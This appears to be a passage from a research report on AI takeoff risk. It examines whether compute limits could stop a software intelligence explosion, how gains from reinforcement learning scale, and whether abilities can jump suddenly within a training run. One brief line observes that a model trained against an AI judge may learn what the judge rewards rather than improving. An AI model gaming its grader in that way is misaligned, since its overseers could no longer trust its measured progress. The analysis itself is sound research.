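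The versions give different results because computation became much cheaper over the decade while frontier models became much larger. As prices fell, companies bought so much compute that wages shrank as a share of their costs, as expected if compute can replace labour. But the cost of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their budgets on such experiments, as expected if labour can't replace these experiments.

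| Data or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, while 2.58 is above it. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling of more than 300-fold, which would hardly matter at first. So the raw-compute version consistently suggests a weak bottleneck or none, though it doesn't establish that σ is above 1.

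The frontier-experiment version has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used one third as much for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant and puts training compute on both sides of the equation they fitted. The equation accounts for 98% of the variation, but the overlap makes this weak evidence that the version is right. The one-third ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, but the estimate that 90% of research and development compute went to experiments that year implies that research used nine times as much as training. The two figures may define research differently. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

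Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. The review *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that it is unclear whether experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. If they must, it says, a software intelligence explosion looks impossible. The review's co-authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

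### Ways around the bottleneck

Tom Davidson collected replies to the bottleneck objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The objection often relies on estimates of ρ from other industries, which range from about −1.2 to −0.15 and imply ceilings on the speed-up of between 2-fold and 100-fold. Epoch AI, for example, used an estimate for American manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7. Davidson replies that the ratio of labour to capital typically changes by a factor of about two in such studies, while an explosion would change it by many factors of ten.

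The CES formula shows how serious this problem is. With equal weights, doubling labour raises output by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 40% if ρ is −0.2. Hardly any study could detect that difference, yet more labour can raise output without limit in the first case and at most 32-fold in the second. This reply is sound, but it only removes evidence for a low ceiling, without providing any for a high one.

**Smaller experiments.** Researchers can sometimes predict how a method will perform in a large model from a series of small ones. If they can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand with the compute needed for one at full size. The success of scaling laws, which predict pretraining loss from model size and data, shows that reliable extrapolation is possible for some questions. But a thousandfold saving is a one-time gain. Whitfill and Wu point out that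 a fixed ability to extrapolate leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. To change it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating.

More capable researchers would choose experiments better, wasting fewer chips on bad ideas and stopping failing runs earlier. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. Estimates from manufacturing don't capture this effect because they concern more workers rather than smarter ones. But the survey result is a guess from a small group, and it doesn't cover how much AI better than the best employee would add.

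**More efficient use of chips.** When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If those experiments stayed useful, both AI labour and experiments would grow as software improved, and the bottleneck would disappear even on fixed hardware. But the laboratory will also use the better algorithms to train a more capable frontier model. If the useful experiments are those close to the frontier, each still takes the same fraction of the laboratory's chips, so it can't run more of them.

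Davidson replies that if this objection were right, algorithmic progress would already have slowed. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against the extreme case in which such experiments are indispensable, but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period and part of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs rather than new discoveries.

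Davidson also considers a ceiling below 10-fold implausible, given how much abundant labour could do, and doubts one below 30-fold. This is his own judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. His stronger argument is that AI developers would switch to whichever route needs the least compute. Without training a new model, for example, they could improve the software that lets a model use tools. But some routes may offer only small gains, and a laboratory that needs a new frontier model can't avoid large experiments by improving that software.

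Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He suggests that the exact value matters little early on, but with 900 times the labour, the speed-up would be 10-fold at −0.2 and 30-fold at 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute by a factor of 100,000 within a year on fixed hardware. With ρ at −0.2 and the assumptions used earlier, even unlimited labour would take about 18 years to do this. His forecast therefore depends on ρ being closer to zero, ideas staying easier to find than assumed, or experiments needing less compute as software improves.

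### Gains that appear only in larger training runs

Limited compute could also slow progress outside experiments. Some algorithms help only at large scale, so part of the measured progress in software may come from having more chips.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared small versions of the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest loss target and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

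Most other innovations had small effects that didn't depend on scale. The team removed improvements such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word order one at a time, and found that most saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so the combined improvement over the LSTM was only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold improvement you get by multiplying the separate gains.

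The researchers then extrapolated to the size of training runs in 2023.

| Source of efficiency gain, 2012–2023 | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Switch from LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| Innovations that help equally at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

This total, from a revised version of the paper, is about half the earlier estimate. Two changes still account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. After a developer adopted the Transformer, the advantage of that architecture over the LSTM kept growing with every larger training run, even if nobody invented anything else.

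The choice of comparison can even make efficiency appear to improve when it hasn't. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each token. These models' efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of two when measured against ordinary Transformers.

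These results are tentative. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimates for 2023 extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. The main finding holds when the researchers change the measured difference in scaling by 25% in either direction. But they had little guidance on how best to scale LSTMs, and a better-tuned one might narrow the gap. The study also ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

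Fixed hardware would not prevent a single large gain of this kind. A leading laboratory already trains at enormous scale, so a new design that improved on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM would make its models better immediately. Such a design would be hard to find, because its advantage might not show up in small experiments. If compute stayed fixed, the advantage would also stop growing after the laboratory switched to the new design.

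### Gains that come from better data

Ho argues in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that new algorithms alone can't explain the pace of software progress. DeepSeek-V3 was released almost six years after GPT-2 and has a fairly similar design. If software improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Ho thinks much of the difference came from better training data.

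Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now filter those pages, adjust the mixture and add text written by other models. Training on a stronger model's output, known as distillation, can save much compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from, with about 3% of the compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the stronger model, and copying an existing model doesn't by itself produce a better one. Distillation therefore better explains why capable models now take less compute to train than why frontier models improve.

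Ho noted in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Data also explains this better than scale does. If better data was responsible, AI researchers might be able to keep improving models on fixed hardware by cleaning text, writing new examples and building better training tasks. Ho thinks it possible that better reinforcement learning tasks alone could cause an explosion. But data improvements might also depend on scale, and researchers would still need to train models to find out which data helped.

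Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. RLVR lets AI generate its own practice material in mathematics and coding, but a model learning biology may have to wait for slow, expensive physical experiments. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Forethought expects data limits to slow an explosion but not prevent it. A data shortage could also keep an acceleration narrow, with AI research continuing to accelerate while progress in other fields lagged.

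### How fast software has really improved

Software progress may have been faster than the usual estimates of r assume. Several of those estimates use threefold a year, a figure from a 2024 study that Ho led. He now thinks tenfold is more likely once reinforcement learning and other late stages of training are included, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Replacing threefold with tenfold would roughly double r, as in the earlier calculation.

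That makes an explosion look more likely, while the dependence on scale and data makes it look less likely. The corrections also interact, because if the additional progress came from using familiar algorithms in larger runs, a higher measured rate isn't evidence that extra researchers would achieve more. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he had previously believed, but that the bottlenecks aren't strong enough to rule it out.

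Ho puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in one year at about 15%. This is within Davidson's range of 10–40%, even though Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks and Davidson doubts them. In a later comment for Epoch AI, Ho wrote that it is more useful to ask how much compute limits progress than whether it does. Whitfill and Cunningham, writing for METR, don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

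### Experiments that could settle the matter

The most direct test is the randomised trial of labour and compute that Cunningham and colleagues propose. The differences between teams must be large to reveal a ceiling. With compute fixed and equal weights on labour and compute, 100 times the labour would raise output 10-fold if ρ is 0, 6-fold if it is −0.2 and 3.3-fold if it is −0.5. Only AI agents could supply that much labour, and the developer would also have to vary the agents' compute. If they made little progress even with plenty of chips, the cause would be their own weaknesses rather than a shortage of experiments.

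A developer could check the frontier-experiment version against its own records. It could work out the smallest experiment that would have revealed the benefit of each improvement it now uses. If that size has grown in step with the company's largest training runs, more labour can't easily make up for limited compute. If it has stayed roughly constant, small experiments remain useful and the raw-compute version is closer to the truth.

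Ho recommends repeating the comparisons of old and new algorithms at larger scales, and measuring the gains from data and from the later stages of training separately. A simple design is to train old and new algorithms on both old and new data, at several scales. This would show which gains grow with scale and which a laboratory could obtain on the chips it already has. A serious obstacle is the amount of compute these tests need. Gundlach's team worked at small scale because it had little compute, and few organisations other than the leading developers could run such tests near the frontier.

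A trial that ended after a month could mistake a temporary bottleneck for a lasting one. A team that suddenly received a hundred times the labour might spend its first weeks queueing for chips, and only later find methods that need fewer of them. Davidson notes that estimates of ρ tend to be closer to zero over longer periods, because people eventually reorganise their work around whichever input is plentiful.

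## Predicting what more reinforcement learning will yield

A developer can also improve a model without a new pretraining run by giving it more reinforcement learning (RL). Judging the risk of a takeoff therefore requires knowing how much ability a given amount of RL adds and how far the gains spread beyond the training tasks.

### How RLVR works

The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, often 16. Each attempt contains written reasoning followed by an answer. A program marks the answers, usually 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, and then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

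advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 2 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. The training program makes every token in the two correct attempts more likely and every token in the other 14 slightly less likely. It also limits how much a single update can change these probabilities. The updated model then attempts more problems, and the cycle repeats for thousands of steps in a long run.

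Rare results have the most influence. If 15 of 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of only +0.26, while the one failure has −3.87. If all succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, describes a filter for such cases. The system first makes a few attempts at a problem, then drops it if too many or too few succeed.

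RLVR works best on problems that the model can already solve some of the time. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success. A stronger base model succeeds more often, so it can learn from harder problems. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained chess models on human behaviour and then improved them through RLVR. They found that the level RL can reach depends partly on pretraining.

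### The S-shaped curve

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours testing whether a developer can forecast the gains. (One GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour.) They held back 1,000 mathematics problems from training and measured the model's pass rate on them every 100 steps. They then fitted this curve:

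pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, and C is the compute spent on RL. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. A higher B means a smaller increase in compute takes the model from slow early progress to near the ceiling.

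For example, take a model that starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches the midpoint after 4,000 GPU-hours. After 16,000 GPU-hours, it reaches 54% if B is 1 and 58% if B is 2, with the same ceiling in both cases.

The largest test used 100,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. For a larger model, a curve extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000 also matched the results. Three repeated runs gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other.

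These results show that the early part of a stable run can predict the later part, but not that a developer can predict the effect of changing the training method. The fitted ceiling applies to one model, one set of training data and one method, and Khatri and colleagues found several ways to raise it. In an early version of their method, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer attempts, larger batches and a larger starting model also raised it. The larger model surpassed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

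Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower performance ceilings. A developer that compares methods only in short runs could therefore choose the wrong one and underestimate what a better method would achieve.

### Does the curve level off?

Reports from 2026 generally show smooth gains, but they differ on whether those gains level off. Microsoft AI reports log-linear gains in performance over many thousands of steps, meaning that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the same pattern on training problems, both for success on a single attempt and for at least one success in 16 attempts.

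Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both kinds of curve to the first 200 steps of two RL runs, then continued the runs to step 350, using nearly twice as much compute in total. Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted.

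The earlier example shows why doubling the compute is a weak test. Suppose B is 1 and a developer fits a log-linear curve between 2,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | S-shaped curve | Log-linear forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 8,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 16,000 | 54% | 55% |
| 32,000 | 57% | 60% |
| 128,000 | 59% | 70% |

The forecasts differ by one point after one doubling, which is less than the variation between repeated runs, and by 11 points after four. Most published tests extrapolate by a factor of only two or three, so they provide little evidence for a developer that plans to use ten times as much RL.

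Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested forecasts from small models to a large one. They trained Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems and fitted this relationship, where L is the share of test problems that a model fails and N is its size:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

E(N) sets the starting level for a model of size N, and k(N) is its learning efficiency. If k were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut failures by about a fifth, such as from 50% to 40%. Results from models of up to 32 billion parameters accurately predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the benefit of added size shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. The team also found that a developer can reuse the same problems up to 25 times with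 little loss, so a shortage of fresh problems needn't stop a run immediately.

All of this public evidence comes from runs that are small by frontier standards. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 GPUs, which use 100,000 GPU-hours in half an hour. The chips differ, but the comparison shows how far a developer must extrapolate from this evidence.

A developer can do better with its own runs by setting aside problems before training, fitting both curves at several points in the run, and recording how far each forecast misses. It should do this separately for any ability that could make the model dangerous, because Cheng and colleagues found that individual benchmarks were less predictable than their average. A smooth average could also hide a sudden gain in one ability.

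### New abilities or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model new ways to reason or makes it use its existing ones more often. They usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on a problem is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The RLVR models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when both had many attempts. The base models could also already produce the reasoning that the RLVR models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what RLVR can achieve, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add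 new patterns of reasoning.

A test with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After RLVR, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. The average score with one attempt per problem rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the RLVR model solves only the first.

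Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with ProRL, a method for longer RL training. According to Khatri and colleagues, Liu's team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) later argued that RL can give a model abilities its base model lacks.

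Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that both results are real. Training on mathematics usually raised the score for one attempt and lowered the score for 1,024 attempts. But on BoxNet, a task that their Qwen base model rarely solved, training raised both scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024. On a set of programming problems, adding code to the training data reversed the direction of the change at 1,024 attempts.

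After RL, the Qwen model used fewer strategies to answer each question, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its responses used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to the same question. This is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 1% of the time would be missing from 16 responses 85% of the time.

One mathematical model shows that RL can increase the range of problems solved just by making rare strategies more common. But the model assumes a fixed set of strategies from the start, so it can't show whether RL ever creates a new strategy.

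When k is large, a model can score well on pass@k by luck. Answers to AIME, a mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one with a probability of 64%. Some of the base models' successes at large k may therefore come from bad reasoning and luck. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Wen and colleagues showing that the comparison can change when researchers mark the reasoning as well as the answer.

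Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable matters less for takeoff risk than it seems to. A model that finds the right method once in 1,000 attempts is of little use where nobody can check 1,000 answers. Reliability also compounds over long tasks. If a model must get all 50 steps of a task right, raising its success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of finishing from 0.5% to 61%. Someone testing the model only on whole tasks would see what looks like a new ability, even if the base model could already do every step.

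The dispute matters more for predicting how long RL can keep adding ability. If Yue and colleagues are right, the gains from RL will run out unless developers also improve the base model. The acceleration in pretraining since early 2026 would then raise the limit on what RL can achieve.

### Ord's efficiency argument

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord doubts that developers can keep scaling RL for long. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he argues that a model can learn much less per token from RL than from pretraining. In pretraining, each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of the run. In RLVR, the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns only whether it succeeded, which provides at most 1 bit.

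| Kind of training | Tokens per lesson | Maximum information per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, for most of the run | 1 | about 3 bits |
| RLVR on hard reasoning problems | about 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| RLVR on long software tasks | about 1 million | 0.000001 bits |

Ord estimates an overall efficiency loss of 1,000-fold to 1,000,000-fold. An attempt gives a full bit of information only if the model succeeds half the time. It gives 0.54 bits if the model succeeds 2 times in 16, and 0.08 bits if it succeeds once in 100. A post from the Dwarkesh Podcast likewise argues that, for most of training, each RL attempt takes a lot of compute and its result provides little information.

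These figures are upper limits on learning, as Ord acknowledges. A grader that gives partial credit provides more than one bit. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of an online comment. A constant disadvantage would make every gain require more compute, but it wouldn't make returns fall as training continues. The disadvantage would cause falling returns only if RL became less efficient over time, which could happen as developers move to longer tasks.

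Ord makes a more direct case in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, also from 2025, using OpenAI's published charts for o1 and o3. On AIME problems, 100 times as much RL raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to think with raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Ord estimates that matching the second gain through RL alone would take 10,000 times as much RL. The o3 chart supports his estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% as RL compute grew about 10,000-fold.

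These increases were affordable because RL started out very small compared with pretraining. The table shows how the cost changes as RL grows.

| RL compute, as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute from ten times more RL |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09-fold |
| 10% | 1.8-fold |
| 100% | 5.5-fold |
| 1,000% | 9.2-fold |

A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 Grok 4 had used as much compute for reinforcement learning (RL) as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He expected 10 or 100 times more RL to bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning, after which further gains would no longer be cheap.

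Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's data are thin, because the slopes come from only a few points and OpenAI removed the numbers from the original chart's compute axis. Better methods can also make the curve steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a widely used older one, though these experiments used far less compute than OpenAI did. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was such a small part of the budget.

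Ord's argument about cost is sound for a fixed method, but his forecast assumes that methods will improve little. That assumption is weakest in the case most relevant here, where AI systems in a laboratory are looking for better RL methods. A single change, like the more precise arithmetic, can raise the performance ceiling without more compute.

### The step from GPT-4o to o3

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, and an early edition of Epoch AI's public ECI table shows how the gain from one to the other built up over successive releases. The table's scores differ slightly from the AECI scores of 127 and 149 given earlier.

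| OpenAI model | Release | ECI | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.3 | – |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | 6.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 7.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.2 |

Three quarters of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came with o1, which used relatively little RL compute. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much for o3, and the score rose another 4.5 points. This fits diminishing returns, although the scores are uncertain by a few points and other parts of the training may have changed.

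GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 and scored 11 points higher. Early RL gave a similar or larger gain for perhaps 1% more training compute. This helps explain why developers shifted their attention to RL, and why a training change that adds little compute could surprise anyone tracking only total compute.

Much of the gain from RL comes from longer reasoning. Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the earlier model it probably came from. RL improved the answers somewhat at equal length, but most of the improvement came from letting the model write about 30 times as much. This matters for a software intelligence explosion because if each AI researcher needs 30 times as many tokens, the same chips can run only a thirtieth as many researchers.

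Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year. That decline would offset a 30-fold increase in cost in about one and a half to two years.

### A one-time gain or a lasting faster trend?

In April 2024, progress on the ECI accelerated from about 8 points a year to about 15. In its analysis of four measures, Epoch AI also tested which kinds of curve best predicted later results. For the three measures on which progress sped up, two straight lines described the results best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

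The higher starting point looks like a one-time gain. The steeper slope could be either a lasting change or a temporary catch-up, because it covers a period when RL spending was growing much faster than total training budgets. If progress depended on that growth, the slope should fall once RL makes up a large part of the budget, but until then the two cases would look the same.

If Ord's dates are right, a slowdown should have begun to show in 2026, but none appeared in the first half of the year. The best ECI score rose from about 154 in November 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, which is still about 15 points a year. This is only weak evidence against a simple version of the catch-up explanation, because the period is short and the scores come from two editions of the index. Cotra and Denain also describe a faster fall in pretraining loss, so better base models could have hidden a slowdown in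 the gains from RL.

In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist noticed that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and its progress was roughly steady before and after. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's acceleration could be the same effect of large-scale RL that OpenAI saw earlier.

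This simple explanation doesn't easily fit the timing, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, well before its progress sped up. The explanation works only if the company greatly expanded RL later that year, and Anthropic hasn't published the spending figures needed to check whether it did. The scores for a single company are also few and noisy.

A one-time gain could still be large. Two years at 15 points a year instead of 8 would leave models 14 points ahead, or 21 months of progress at the old pace. On present evidence, a developer shouldn't count on RL alone to sustain the faster trend, but it shouldn't plan for an imminent slowdown either. The most useful test is to record how many points RL adds to the base model for every new model, and how much compute that takes. If the gain per tenfold increase in RL compute keeps falling while the overall pace holds,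 something else is driving progress.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

The three measures that accelerated in the Epoch AI analysis consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where software can check answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Ord expects RL to produce deep but narrow ability. He points to DeepMind's earlier game-playing systems, which RL made superhuman at one game without making them competent at others. Pretraining, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that developers didn't specifically plan for.

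In experiments, training language models on one kind of task sometimes improved their performance on others, but not reliably. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, but not everything else. Forecasts were less accurate for coding and planning than for mathematics.

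Meta reports smooth gains on tasks that Muse Spark did not see in training. This shows that the model did more than memorise answers, though unseen tasks can still closely resemble the training tasks. In some of Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, scores kept rising on problems held back from the training set but stalled on separate benchmarks. A developer who tracked only the held-back problems would have overestimated the general improvement.

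Developers can apply RL directly to open-ended work by using a different grader, instead of relying on transfer. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models: one for science, mathematics and competitive programming; one for longer software tasks; and one for helpfulness and safety. Depending on the task, the reward came from running code, from an AI judge or from a model trained to score answers. The company then trained a single model on the specialists' outputs and finished with a short round of RL.

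This approach extends RL to far more kinds of work, but the forecast is only as reliable as the judge. A rising score may mean that the model writes better answers, or that it has learned what the judge scores highly. The developer needs human experts to score a sample of answers independently, and should trust the curve only while the experts' scores rise with the judge's.

A program can check only part of AI research. It can measure whether a new method lowers pretraining loss, but not whether a research question is worth pursuing. Even the checkable part can take a lot of compute. If each attempt requires an experiment that uses 100 GPU-hours, one group of 16 attempts uses 1,600. A budget of 100,000 GPU-hours, which covered 7,400 training steps on mathematics in the largest run by Khatri and colleagues, would cover only 62 such groups. A shortage of compute for experiments could therefore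 slow both the training of AI systems to do research and the research itself, unless the skills they learn from small experiments carry over to large ones.

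## Judging whether ability can jump within one training run

Average scores over many problems tend to rise smoothly during RL, but ability at one kind of task can stay near zero for most of a run and then rise within a few dozen steps. This can happen because RLVR gives no signal when every attempt in a group fails.

### How a plateau ends

The table uses the pass@k formula to show how often a group of k = 16 attempts contains at least one success. It assumes 48 groups per training step.

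| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Such groups per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.08 (one every 13 steps) |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 15% | 7 |
| 5% | 56% | 27 |
| 20% | 97% | 47 |

Success therefore makes further success easier to learn. Suppose every group with a success raises the success rate by 1% of its current value. The rate would take about 1,170 steps to rise from 0.01% to 0.1%, about 120 more to reach 1%, and only 14 more to reach 10%. A plot of the score would look almost flat for nearly 1,300 steps and then rise suddenly, although the same rule applied throughout. Real runs are less regular, and a very rare success may have no lasting effect.

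In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced such a curve with a small language model, Qwen3-4B. They invented a programming language based on a 2010 puzzle game, Manufactoria, so that the model couldn't have seen any solutions. On one family of puzzles, the model failed all 100 test problems with 128 attempts at each, and ordinary RLVR made no progress.

The team then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, so the model could learn even when no program was fully correct. This helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. The team switched back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps the model solved less than 1% of the problems, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

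Partial credit smooths learning only if it leads towards a full solution. Here it made learning possible without removing the jump. On a harder family of puzzles, it produced no full solutions.

Training on easier tasks first can also get a model past a plateau, if they are the right tasks. Sun and colleagues tried preparing the model with two other sets of puzzles that were about equally difficult. The model learned to solve the target family, which involves patterns, after practising on puzzles about matching colour patterns, but not after practising on puzzles that treated colours as numbers. A developer therefore can't tell from difficulty alone which plateaus will end.

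Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, worked out when a mixture of tasks avoids long plateaus. They analysed a simplified transformer that already knows each step of a calculation and must learn to chain them together. If the training tasks become longer gradually, progress on one length makes the next learnable before learning stalls. If the gap between lengths is large, the reward stays flat for a long time and then jumps. They saw the same contrast when they trained models to multiply numbers with different mixtures of digit lengths, although some plateaus never ended.

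An example shows why the gap matters. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 35% of 10-step tasks, 12% of 20-step tasks, 1.5% of 40-step tasks and 0.02% of 80-step tasks. If the training set includes all four lengths, the model can learn from the shorter tasks immediately. Once it gets 95% of steps right, it completes 1.7% of the 80-step tasks and can start learning from those too.

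Frontier developers train on problems of varying difficulty, which favours steady progress. Sudden gains are more likely for skills that have no easier version in the training set, and after a developer adds a new kind of task that the model can barely do.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about whether abilities appear suddenly before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) became common. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger language models had and smaller ones lacked. They were comparing different models, not measuring how fast one model learns during a training run.

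In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the apparent jumps came from harsh metrics. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. As the model's accuracy on each token rises from 60% to 80% to 95%, its test score rises from 0.6% to 11% to 60%. A metric that gave credit for each token would show steady improvement.

This is a good reason to track finer measures, which can reveal progress before the test score rises. The jump in the test score is still important. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, so for many dangerous tasks the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters.

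Harsh metrics don't explain every sudden jump in ability. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues pretrained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and compared their pretraining loss with their scores on 12 benchmarks. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which cover exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2.

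The loss threshold remained when Du and colleagues used smoother measures for the examination questions, such as the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and it was the same for models of different sizes. They therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that appears only below some level of loss, instead of above some model size. Consistent with this, LLaMA-13B, trained with less compute, beat the much larger GPT-3 on MMLU, one of the examination benchmarks.

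Scores climbed gradually, rather than jumping, once the loss fell below the 2.2 threshold. The study suggests that weaker models' scores are less useful for predicting which abilities will appear, but it provides little evidence that abilities appear suddenly. The 2.2 figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's loss of about 0.9.

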